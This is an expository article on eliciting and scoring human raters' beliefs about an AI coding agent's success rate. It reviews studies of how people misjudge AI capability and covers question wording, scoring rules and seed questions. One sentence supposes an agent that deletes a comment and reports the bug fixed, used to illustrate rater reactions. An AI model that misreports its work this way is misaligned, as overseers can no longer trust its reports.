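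To test the idea, they took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and did about as well on the hardest as on the easiest. They then asked 911 people to try ten problems each and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. The estimates fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, or about 3 points for every 10-point rise in the share of adults who failed a problem.

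People overestimated ChatGPT by nearly 10 points on the easiest problems and underestimated it by more than 15 on the hardest. These errors cancelled out in the average estimate, which was 80%, so a developer who looked only at the average belief error would have found it close to zero. Raters with these beliefs would steer an agent towards easy tasks that it sometimes fails and away from hard ones that it could complete.

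A separate group of 222 people estimated how a randomly chosen person had done, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT. However, the tenth of this group with the highest opinion of other people gave estimates almost identical to those for ChatGPT. So people may picture an AI as something like a very good human mathematician, who still finds hard problems harder than easy ones.

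Dreyfuss and Raux also showed people one of ChatGPT's answers and asked them to revise their estimate for a different, hard problem. By their figures, a success raised the estimate about 13 points more if it came on one of the hardest problems than on one of the easiest. A failure lowered it about 5 points more if it came on an easy problem than on a hard one. People would reason the same way about a pupil, but this reasoning was misleading here because a problem's difficulty for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

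#### A name and a typewriter effect

Another of their experiments tested whether people who project would correct their beliefs with experience. People succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the easy ones to a person and the hard ones to the AI.

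One group worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other worked with a "black box" that had no human features. Of the 59 people who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it both types of problem, compared with 15% of the 58 who worked with the black box. In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the black box group.

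The black box also lowered people's initial opinion of the AI, but it still reduced over-adoption after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for this. It had reduced over-adoption in an earlier sample of 309 people too, but they didn't make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux blamed this on participants who had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the two types of problem "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The evidence that the black box improves people's choices therefore comes only from that second sample, of 117 people. A coding agent that has a name and describes its work in the first person is more like Morgan than the black box, which may encourage its raters to treat it like a human programmer.

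#### Unreasonable mistakes

Outside the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux worked with a parenting website whose chatbot, Dewey, matches each question to answers that people have checked. When it misunderstands a question, it gives a good answer to a different one. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or advice on baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

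One experiment showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. For half the parents, the useless answers were reasonable misunderstandings. The other half saw unreasonable misunderstandings, which other parents had judged equally unhelpful. Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the unreasonable mistakes. When then offered a link to Dewey or a link to articles, 39% of the parents who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people in the first group (1.3%) and 15 in the second (3.3%) then used it, so the evidence on actual use is thin.

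A rater could easily react to a coding agent in the same way. An agent that edits the wrong file because two names look alike has made a mistake that programmers also make. If it deletes a comment and reports that it has fixed the bug, the rater may dismiss the agent as incapable, even if neither mistake is a better predictor of whether it will finish the next job.

#### A result that doesn't fit

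In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tried to confirm that an AI tool's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones, but could not. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams. It got one, three or five wrong, and the errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the rules, it made sense to bid exactly what using the tool was worth to them, so someone who expected it to work half the time and didn't mind the risk would bid 25 cents.

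More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But the difficulty of the failed diagrams made no clear difference. People bid 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.161). A modest effect is still possible, since the margin of error includes a gap of about 3 cents, half the drop from one error to five.

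Difficulty did affect two other results. In a questionnaire, people's expectations of AI in general fell further after errors on simple diagrams than after errors on harder ones. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors bid less if the errors were on simple diagrams. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

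The two sets of experiments may disagree because they gave people different amounts of evidence. In the mathematics study, people saw one answer and had to guess how the AI would do on other problems from their own idea of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues showed ten results in rough order of difficulty, so people could see where the tool failed. Someone who noticed that it failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average bid almost unchanged. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, so a low bid might reflect doubts about their own ability rather than the tool's. Bids are therefore a poor substitute for asking people directly how likely an AI is to succeed.

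#### Which part will last

People tend to judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans, and newer models won't change that habit. How much it misleads them depends on the model. If a current agent failed mostly on jobs that programmers find hard, its raters' instinct would be mostly right. That seems unlikely to hold everywhere, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that seem no harder. A developer can check by comparing its agent's success rates with the difficulty that programmers assign to the same jobs.

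He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) draw the same distinction in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, which studies what people think an AI would choose rather than whether they think it would succeed. They asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make for a human user in economic problems, such as how much risk to take. On average, the predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and each person's predictions leaned towards their own choice. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

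He et al. expect the leaning towards one's own choice to persist because it doesn't depend on what the AI does, but the gap between GPT-4o and the average person may close in later models. A rater who has to imagine the rest of a run may make a similar mistake by assuming that the agent will take the same next step they would.

### Treating an AI's abilities as a single ability

Someone who has watched a coding agent write good patches may conclude that it's good at programming, and therefore good at rewrites. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested whether people make this kind of inference more readily about AI than about other people. They gave 203 online workers sixteen sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, workers estimated their own score and that of another player, described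 as either a person or an AI system. Two-thirds of the workers then learned the true scores.

The experimenters picked human and AI players with similar accuracy on each topic, but people who received no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves on average, and the human player only 0.8 points above. Feedback narrowed this difference, though workers still rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 points higher after sixteen sets than human players who had done just as well.

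To find out what abilities people attributed to the other player, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, which test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Its basic formula is

score = f(ability − difficulty)

where f turns the difference into a number of correct answers, with some randomness. They fitted this formula to the workers' estimates instead of the real scores, so that "ability" meant the ability a worker believed the player had. One version gave the player a single ability, and another gave it a separate ability for each topic.

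The version with separate abilities better predicted the workers' later estimates for both human and AI players, so people do notice that an AI is better at some topics than at others. But the abilities they attributed to an AI were much more strongly correlated across topics than those they attributed to a person, though the true abilities of the two kinds of player followed nearly the same pattern. For example, after the first round, workers paired with a weak AI lowered their estimates by similar amounts for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low.

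This result should still hold, even though the language models in the study date from before 2023. Because the scores were so similar, the difference must come mainly from how people think about something described as an AI. Whether this thinking misleads raters today depends on the agent. If it succeeds about equally often at patches, tests and rewrites, raters who expect this will be right.

Dreyfuss and Raux modeled people who combine this assumption with full projection of human difficulty. Suppose the AI beats people at hard tasks and loses to them at easy ones. Someone who gives it only the hard tasks sees it do well, concludes that it has more ability than a person, and hands over the easy tasks too. Using the AI for only one kind of task is therefore never a stable outcome in their model, even when it is the most profitable choice. Never using it is always stable, because a person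 who doesn't use an AI never sees evidence that would change their mind, and the same is true of raters who keep choosing the patch.

### Taking length and confidence for correctness

People also judge an AI by how its answers sound. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had to rely largely on the explanation.

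Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they gave the correct one the higher estimate about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experimenters also measured each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This measure ranked the correct answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, but the models' responses didn't fully convey that information to participants.

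In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations in three tones and at different lengths. Depending on the tone, an explanation began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, in about 9 words. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so neither tone nor length indicated whether the answer was right.

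A surer tone and a longer explanation each raised people's estimates, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on this with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, and the data favoured no real difference by about four to one. Following the tone was reasonable, since people usually mean something when they say they are unsure. The experimenters calculated that people's estimates would have been more accurate if the model's tone had matched its internal confidence.

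Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This result is harder to generalize because the experimenters chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence. On these questions, GPT-3.5 got 55% correct and PaLM 2, a Google model, got 50%. Anyone who expected the models to match their accuracy on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident. The figures would be different for a current model, but tone and length probably still affect readers.

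The participants were judging finished answers, so this error is partly a misreading of the work itself. It becomes a mistaken belief about capability when a rater concludes from a long, confident plan that the agent will carry it out. It is plausible that raters do this, but there seems to be no published experiment that varies the length or tone of an agent's commentary and asks people to predict how the unfinished run will end.

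### Remembering an older model

An accurate belief about AI capability can be wrong a year later. When Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Tools may account for some of the rise, but a person who still expected the best model to score 8% would have a belief error of −66 points.

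People who study AI have also underestimated its progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) both underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of mathematics problems. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews the institute's 2022 tournament, in which the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Those questions also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result is only weak evidence about AI expertise in particular. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that raters with technical backgrounds have up-to-date beliefs about AI.

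*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months up to a survey in April and May. The rise shows that people are reacting to events, but their expectations could still be too low, or could now be too high.

The general public and the people who build AI hold very different views of what AI can do. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed US adults and Anthropic employees. They found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among the adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of the employees.

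These answers don't show whether the public or the employees are right. The first question is about the future, the second compares people who do different jobs, and employees of an AI company may be too optimistic about its products. But if staff at a company like this write the instructions for raters recruited from the public, the two groups may start with very different ideas of what the model can do, and neither group's ideas can replace a measured success rate.

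Raters who want to catch up will find it difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody maintains a single, continuously updated account of what AI can do, and calls the resulting picture "fragmented and often outdated". None of these surveys asked people for a current model's chance of success at a stated task and then ran the model to check. Until someone does, it's unclear whether outdated pessimism or the high expectations in the trivia study will be more common among raters in late 2026. The same rater could overrate the agent on familiar jobs and not realise that it can now do others.

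### A test item for each error

A developer can check raters for each of these habits using jobs on which it has already measured the current agent's success rate. The table gives one possible item for each habit.

| Habit | Test item | Sign of the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising from one answer | Ask for the agent's chance of finishing a rewrite, show one failed run of an unrelated job, then ask again | The estimate drops, although failures on the one job don't predict failures on the other |
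| Judging by human difficulty | Pair a job that programmers find easy and the agent often fails with one that they find hard and the agent usually finishes | Raters give the first job the better chance |
| Treating abilities as one | Ask about several kinds of work on which the agent's success rates are far apart | The estimates are much closer together than the success rates |
| Trusting length and confidence | Show two groups the same opening of a run, with brief, neutral comments for one group and long, confident comments for the other | The second group gives higher estimates |
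| Remembering an older model | Pair a job that only the current agent can finish with one that neither it nor its predecessor can | Raters give both jobs a low chance |

The second job in the last row is meant to separate raters who know about the improvement from raters who are optimistic about everything. An optimist would give both jobs a high chance, while a well-informed rater would give only the first a high chance.

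Developers should examine the answers to each item separately, because an average can hide large errors in opposite directions, as it did for the mathematics problems. They also need to remeasure the success rates whenever the agent changes, because it may now usually finish a job it used to fail, and a rater whom the old answer key marks as too optimistic may be right.

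## Defining the capability and wording the questions

Developers have to define what they are asking about before they can measure a rater's error. Suppose a rater gives the coding agent a 75% chance of finishing a rewrite, and it succeeds in 60% of the developer's runs. Both numbers could be right if the rater was thinking of the tests that come with the code and the developer counted only runs that also passed a hidden set. The 15-point difference would then not be a belief error. Most of the research on how to ask about beliefs comes from economists and psychologists, who tested students and people recruited online, and none of it tested raters.

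### What the number refers to

*Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Meyer and Booker's 1990 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists questions "open to differing interpretations" among the common difficulties. Meyer and Booker advise giving experts background, assumptions and definitions with each question. A question about whether an agent can rewrite a module would therefore name the module, the tools the agent may use, the time limit and the test for success.

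Any of these can change the rate a lot. An agent that finishes 60% of its rewrites in two hours might finish 35% in thirty minutes, and even fewer if it can't run the tests itself. The criterion for success also has to match what the developers value. If a finished rewrite is worth 10 only when a maintainer would accept it, the share of runs that pass automated tests is the wrong rate to use, even if it is easy to measure.

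The agent doesn't do the same thing every time, so "Will it finish?" and "How often would it finish?" are different questions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, work out the difference for automatic estimates of a language model's chance of success. They measure an estimate's squared error against the result of a single answer (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and against the success rate over many answers. On average, the first error is higher by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the success rate. So a rater who correctly gives the agent a 60% chance of succeeding at a rewrite would have an average squared error of 0.24 when judged on single runs, and of 0 when judged on the rate.

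A single run is also a poor guide to a model's success rate. Yang and colleagues estimated the chance that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, would solve a mathematics problem at least once in 64 tries. A hypothetical estimator that used the correctness of one particular answer to each problem as its estimate had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.0005 for an estimator given the success rate.

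If the agent will get several tries, developers need another number. When runs are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, the agent succeeds at least once in three tries 94% of the time, but on all three only 22% of the time. Attempting the rewrite is worth 8.7 if one success is enough and −5.7 if all three tries must succeed. Raters can't always convert one figure into another, because 60% may be an average over many bugs. If the agent always fixes 60% of them and never fixes the rest, both figures are 60%. The question should therefore state the number of tries and how many must succeed.

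The question should also name the version of the agent, because training can raise the success rate above the 70% break-even point. If this round of training will raise it from 60% to 75%, the rewrite will be worth 5 instead of 2, which is more than the patch is worth. A rater who answers 75% could then be overestimating today's agent by 15 points or be exactly right about the trained one. Developers can ask about both versions, but raters would have to forecast the trained agent's success rate.

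### Five ways to ask

The table gives a poor and a better wording for each format. "Version 12" stands for whichever version the developer means.

| Format | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How good is the agent at rewrites? | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that version 12 rewrites this module in one two-hour run and passes all the hidden tests? |
| Count | How many rewrites out of 100 would the agent manage? | Suppose we start version 12 on this rewrite 100 separate times, for two hours each. On average, how many runs would pass all the hidden tests? |
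| Range | Give a range for the agent's success rate. | Think of the share of two-hour runs at this rewrite in which version 12 would pass all the hidden tests. Give a figure with a 5% chance of being too high, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. |
| Ranking | Rank these jobs by difficulty. | Rank these six jobs by version 12's chance of passing all the hidden tests in one two-hour run, best chance first. |
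| Free text | What do you think of the agent? | If version 12 failed at this rewrite in a two-hour run, what would most likely have gone wrong? What have you seen it do that makes you think so? |

A probability is the most useful answer because a developer can compare it directly with both the measured success rate and the break-even point. Its main weakness is that some people say 50% when they mean they have no idea. A separate "I don't know" box lets them say so directly.

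Counts are ambiguous, although they seem more concrete. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy points out that a belief about a frequency is a distribution, so someone who gives one number could be reporting its average, median or most likely value. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent knows the framework behind a module and a 40% chance that it doesn't. The rater expects it to finish 90% of runs if it knows the framework and 30% if it doesn't. The chance that one run succeeds is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, but the most likely count out of 100 is 90, and the median is about 87. This rater should choose the patch, because 66% is below the break-even point, yet could honestly answer "90". Healy recommends asking for the probability of a single case. The words "on average" in the better wording are meant to steer raters to 66, though some will probably overlook them.

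Some evidence favours asking for counts rather than probabilities. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* reports three experiments in which college students answered 40 general-knowledge questions and judged how likely each answer was to be right. Some gave a probability, and others said how many out of 100 questions they would get right when they felt this certain. The counts tended to be lower and less scattered, and fewer of them expressed complete certainty. However, lower estimates help only people who are overconfident, and these students were judging their own answers, not a model's. A developer who wants to use counts should first try both wordings on tasks with known success rates.

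Within a project, developers should ask raters for only probabilities or only counts. Healy cites work by Leo and Stelnicki showing that people's beliefs about frequencies don't follow from their beliefs about single cases as probability theory requires. If raters answered in probabilities before a briefing and in counts after it, part of any difference in their answers could come from the change of format.

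A range shows whether a rater thinks the break-even point is a real possibility. Someone who answers 40%, 65% and 85% is much less sure of the patch than someone who answers 60%, 65% and 69%. But the middle figure can't replace a probability. The rater who was unsure about the framework would give a middle figure of 90%, although the chance of success is 66%. Healy gets the whole distribution by dividing the scale into bins and asking for the probability of each. The bins have to be the same for everyone, because people assign more total probability to a range when it is divided into more bins.

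Rankings are quick and test discrimination without asking raters to think in percentages, but they don't show how far apart the jobs are or where the break-even point falls among them. With the poor wording in the table, raters may also rank the jobs by how hard programmers would find them.

Free-text answers can't be used to calculate a belief error. They are most useful in a pilot, where they can show that raters misread a question. For example, if several raters write that the agent would probably run out of time, but the developer set no time limit, the question needs rewording.

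### How firmly a rater holds a belief

Two raters can both give a model a 90% chance of success but differ in how easily they would change their minds. Prior strength measures this difference by treating a belief as a tally of imagined earlier runs. Raters can't report such a tally, but they can say what they would think after one more run. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked participants to imagine that an AI's next answer was correct, and then that it was incorrect, and to estimate in each case the chance that the AI would be correct on the following trial. For the coding agent, the question could be: "Suppose version 12's next run at this rewrite fails. What chance would you then give it of passing on the run after that?"

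Let b be the belief now, u the belief after one more success and d the belief after one more failure. A rater with prior strength n reasons as if they had already watched n runs, of which bn succeeded. A success makes that bn + 1 out of n + 1, and a failure makes it bn out of n + 1:

u = (bn + 1) / (n + 1)

d = bn / (n + 1)

Multiplying out the first equation gives un + u = bn + 1, so n(u − b) = 1 − u. The second gives dn + d = bn, so n(b − d) = d. Each answer therefore yields its own estimate of n:

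n = (1 − u) / (u − b)

n = d / (b − d)

A rater who says 90% now, 91% after a success and 82% after a failure has a prior strength of 0.09 / 0.01 = 9 by the first formula and 0.82 / 0.08 = 10.25 by the second. Rounding can explain the gap. A rater with a strength of exactly 10 should say 90.9% after a success, and rounding that to 91% changes the first formula's result from 10 to 9. Any answer from 90.5% to 91.5% rounds to 91%, and the first formula gives strengths from 19 down to 5.7 over that range. For answers that round to 82%, the second formula gives strengths between 9.6 and 11.

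The failure question works better here because a failure moves this rater's belief nine times as far as a success, so rounding matters less. For a rater who believes 10%, the success question works better. By the same arithmetic, a confident rater may be right to react more to failures than to successes. The two formulas can show when the reaction is too lopsided. A rater who would go from 90% to 91% after a success, but from 90% to 70% after a failure, has strengths of 9 and 3.5, and no single tally can produce both.

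A developer who knows the strength of a rater's belief can work out how much evidence would change the rater's choice. Suppose the rater with a belief of 90% and a strength of 10 watches runs that succeed 60% of the time, and gives each run full weight. The belief falls to the 70% break-even point after 20 runs, because (9 + 12) / (10 + 20) = 0.7. At a strength of 100, it would take 200 runs.

Many people's answers can't be used in this way. Some expect a success to lower the AI's chances, and others don't change their estimate at all, which would imply an infinite prior strength. Biswas and colleagues could use only 3,430 of their recorded belief changes under their strictest check, and 5,670 under a looser one. Developers should expect to lose a large share of raters on this question, or to ask some of them again after explaining it.

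*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) instead asks people how confident they are that their stated probability is within three percentage points of the correct one. This is easier to answer, but the accompanying payment rewards people for landing close to the correct number, which can pull their estimate away from the chance of success. If the tally is modeled in the standard way, as a beta distribution, the earlier rater with a belief of 90% and a strength of 10 sees a 23% chance that the true rate is within three points of 90%, but a 43% chance that it is between 94% and 100%. That rater has a better chance of winning the prize by saying 97% than by saying 90%. Developers who want to use this question for success rates should leave it unpaid.

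### Paying for honest answers

Raters have little reason to think hard about a number that doesn't affect them, and some will give the answer they think their employer wants. A scoring rule deals with this by basing a payment on the probability a rater states and the actual outcome. The rule is proper if raters earn the most, on average, by stating what they believe.

A payment rule can look fair and still not be proper, because it can pay raters more on average for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a developer pays a rater q dollars if the run succeeds and 1 − q dollars if it fails, where q is the rater's stated chance of success. A rater who believes the chance is 60% can expect 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q dollars, which is highest at q = 1. That rater would earn 52 cents on average by reporting 60% and 60 cents by reporting 100%. Healy's 2026 lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, use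 this linear rule as an example of what to avoid.

The Brier score is proper. It gives a penalty of (q − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the rater's belief is p, the penalty they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the answer, and the first is zero only when q = p, so a rater minimizes the expected penalty by answering honestly. This is also why Yang and colleagues' two scores differ by μ(1 − μ).

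The logarithmic score is proper too. Its penalty is −log q after a success and −log(1 − q) after a failure, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a failure is 4.6 after an estimate of 99%, twice as much as after an estimate of 90%. Under the Brier score, the penalties are 0.98 and 0.81. If a rater estimates 100% and the model fails, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. No developer can turn that into a payment, so raters would have to keep their estimates between, say, 1% and 99%.

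If a developer pays raters by either score, the score works as intended only for raters who care only about their average earnings. A cautious rater may give an answer closer to 50% to avoid a very low payment. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) avoids this problem by offering a single prize and letting the score set the chance of winning it. In the usual version, for a stated probability q, that chance is 1 − (1 − q)² after a success and 1 − q² after a failure. A rater who believes 80% and says so has a 96% chance of the prize if the run succeeds and a 36% chance if it fails, or 84% overall. Saying 70% would lower the overall chance to 83%. Because there is only one prize, a rater's attitude to risk no longer matters, as long as they want the best chance of winning.

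#### When the explanation gets in the way

Many people don't respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on a question with an obvious answer. They told students the probability that a red urn had been selected, then asked them to report that probability. They also told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning $8. One group of 60 could see the exact chance of winning for each possible answer, and another 60 could not.

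The students who saw the incentives gave a wrong answer 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true figure was not 50%, the first group's reports fell between that figure and 50% in 28% of cases, compared with 6% for the second group. Some students explained that answering 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Another group learned their chance of winning only after each round, and their rate of wrong answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

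The effect was smaller but in the same direction when students had to work out a probability from evidence, which is closer to what raters do. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the centre, but it uses the original data rather than a new experiment.

This distortion would hide part of the error that developers are looking for in raters' beliefs. If a rater believes the agent finishes 90% of rewrites but reports 75%, and the measured rate is 60%, the error appears to be 15 points instead of 30. The distortion could also hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of competition in which men were more overconfident than women, and the gap disappeared from the reported beliefs when participants saw the details of the incentives.

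Paying may not be worth the trouble. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule took more time and effort than an unpaid question and led to larger errors. They also tested a method in which people in effect choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. Healy favours a version of this, set out as a list of such choices, because it requires only that people take the better option on each row. In the online test, the betting method also led to larger errors than the unpaid question, but smaller ones than the binarized rule.

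Danz and colleagues cite older studies in which paying people did improve their answers, so the evidence is mixed. For raters who work online and have no obvious reason to misreport, asking without a bonus for accuracy is a sensible default. If developers offer a bonus, they can tell raters that accurate answers earn the most and give the formula to anyone who asks. In Danz and colleagues' experiment, one of the 60 students who weren't given the payment details asked for them.

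#### Payments that backfire

No scoring rule guarantees honest answers if raters care about the result for reasons other than the scoring payment. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes this as perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying for beliefs. For example, a rater who will lose their contract if the agent fails would value a prize more in that case, and can raise their chance of winning it then by understating the agent's chance of success.

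A bonus can also change the preference comparison. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, study payments for beliefs about a choice the same person is making. Suppose raters pick the rewrite or the patch and then earn a bonus for predicting whether their pick will succeed. If the patch always works, raters can guarantee the full bonus by choosing it and giving it a 100% chance of success. Some raters will choose the patch for that reason, and the developer will mistake their choice for a preference. Asking every rater about both options, whichever one they choose, removes this incentive.

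### Why a trust score can't replace a prediction

Trust questionnaires are popular partly because they are quick. Biswas and colleagues had participants estimate the system's accuracy and also rate statements about trusting and relying on it from 1 to 5. But a rating of 4 isn't a probability, so a developer can't subtract a measured success rate from it or tell whether it is above or below 70%. A single rating of the agent also can't show that a rater expects patches to work and rewrites to fail, and the choice depends on that difference.

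Participants who scored one point higher on a questionnaire about general trust in automation estimated the AI's capability 8.4 points higher, on average, before seeing it attempt the task. This could help a developer guess which raters will start out optimistic. It also suggests that a trust score partly reflects an attitude the rater had before seeing the AI, and a success rate can't show whether that attitude is correct.

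### Whether asking changes the ratings

Asking a rater to estimate the agent's probability of success could make them consider it when comparing two openings that they might otherwise have judged on code quality alone. This may well improve the feedback, but the developer would then be measuring the beliefs of raters who behave differently from those who are never asked.

There seems to be no published test of this with raters. In laboratory games where players state what they expect their opponent to do, asking for these predictions has mostly made no significant difference to their later moves. The same players went against their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. So a rater could correctly say 60% and still choose the rewrite.

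A developer can test whether asking for estimates changes the ratings by asking a random half of the raters for estimates before they rate, then comparing how often each half picks the rewrite. Reliably detecting a change from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 raters in each half if each made one choice. Asking only after the ratings avoids influencing them, but raters may then adjust their estimates to justify their choices. If the developer only needs to know what a pool of raters believes on average, asking a separate random sample from the same pool is safer.

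## Scoring raters on questions with known answers

A rater who gives the coding agent a 90% chance of finishing one rewrite may be right about that rewrite and wrong about most others. Developers can check how accurate a rater's estimates generally are by asking seed questions, whose answers they know and the rater does not. Risk analysts have scored experts with seed questions since the late 1980s, and most of the evidence in this section comes from their panels of volcanologists, engineers, doctors and other specialists. Nobody seems to have published a test of the method on people who rate AI models.

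### Building the seed set

Developers need tasks that the agent did not train on, because practice would inflate its success rate. They run the agent on each task many times, with the same tools, time limit and test for success that the question will state, and record how often it succeeds. If it succeeds in 60% of runs, the margin of error is about 19 points either way with 25 runs and about 10 with 100. Even 25 runs on each of 40 tasks means 1,000 runs, or 2,000 hours of agent time at two hours each. The margin of error for the average success rate across those 40 tasks would be about 3 points, so a few runs per task are enough to detect whether raters are generally too optimistic, but not to mark a rater wrong about a single task.

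The mix of tasks needs as much care. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics study, people overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, so a seed set of easy problems would have shown only optimism. A set of 40 coding tasks could include:

- ten that programmers find easy and the agent usually finishes
- ten that programmers find hard and the agent often fails
- ten that programmers find easy and the agent often fails
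- ten that programmers find hard and the agent usually finishes

Raters who think of the agent as a human programmer will do well on the twenty tasks where human and AI difficulty match and badly on the twenty where they differ. Everyday rating work may include few tasks of the second kind, so an overall score should weight each group by how often raters encounter it. Including tasks with success rates near the break-even probability also helps, because a small error in a rater's estimate there can change the rater's choice.

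Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank seed questions by subject and timing. The best are on the same subject as the real questions and have answers that become known only after the experts respond. The last resort is a question about the past from a neighbouring subject. Analysts studying volcanoes or epidemics seldom get the best kind, but AI developers can always create it by collecting estimates before they run the agent, so that no answer exists to leak.

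Hanea and Nane also advise asking seed questions in exactly the same format as the real ones and avoiding questions that only test memory. They recommend having a couple of specialists help write the questions, although those specialists can't then take part as experts. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, add that a seed question should be neither easy to guess nor too hard for an expert to form a reasonable view on.

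Seed questions become less useful with reuse, because raters can share answers with each other and learn the answer to any question they get feedback on. Developers need a reserve of unused questions and must run the agent again whenever it changes.

Many annotation projects already include questions with known answers, often called gold questions. A gold question might show two patches, one of which doesn't compile, and ask which is better under the project's rules. Any attentive rater who has read the rules should get it right, so a few misses are a good reason to check someone's work. But a rater can pass every gold question and still overestimate the agent by 30 points. Seed questions differ because a careful reader can't work out the answers from the page. Even a good rater will miss some, so only the pattern over many questions is informative.

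### Scoring probabilities

Suppose a rater gives the agent a 90% chance on each of 40 tasks, and it then completes 24 of them in one run each. The rater's Brier score, the average squared-error penalty, is

(24 × 0.1² + 16 × 0.9²) / 40 = 0.33

A rater who said 60% every time would score

(24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 40 = 0.24

The score mixes calibration with discrimination. To separate them, developers can group a rater's answers by stated probability and use the formula

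Brier score = average of (stated − observed)² − average of (observed − overall)² + overall × (1 − overall)

"Stated" is the probability the rater gave to a group of tasks, "observed" is the share of that group the agent completed, and "overall" is the share of all the tasks it completed. The average of (stated − observed)² penalizes poor calibration, and the average of (observed − overall)² rewards discrimination. The rest of the score is 0.24 for everyone who answers these 40 questions.

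| Rater's answers | Tasks completed | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 40 | 24 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 60% on all 40 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% on 20, 40% on 20 | 16 and 8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100% on 20, 60% on 20 | 16 and 8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

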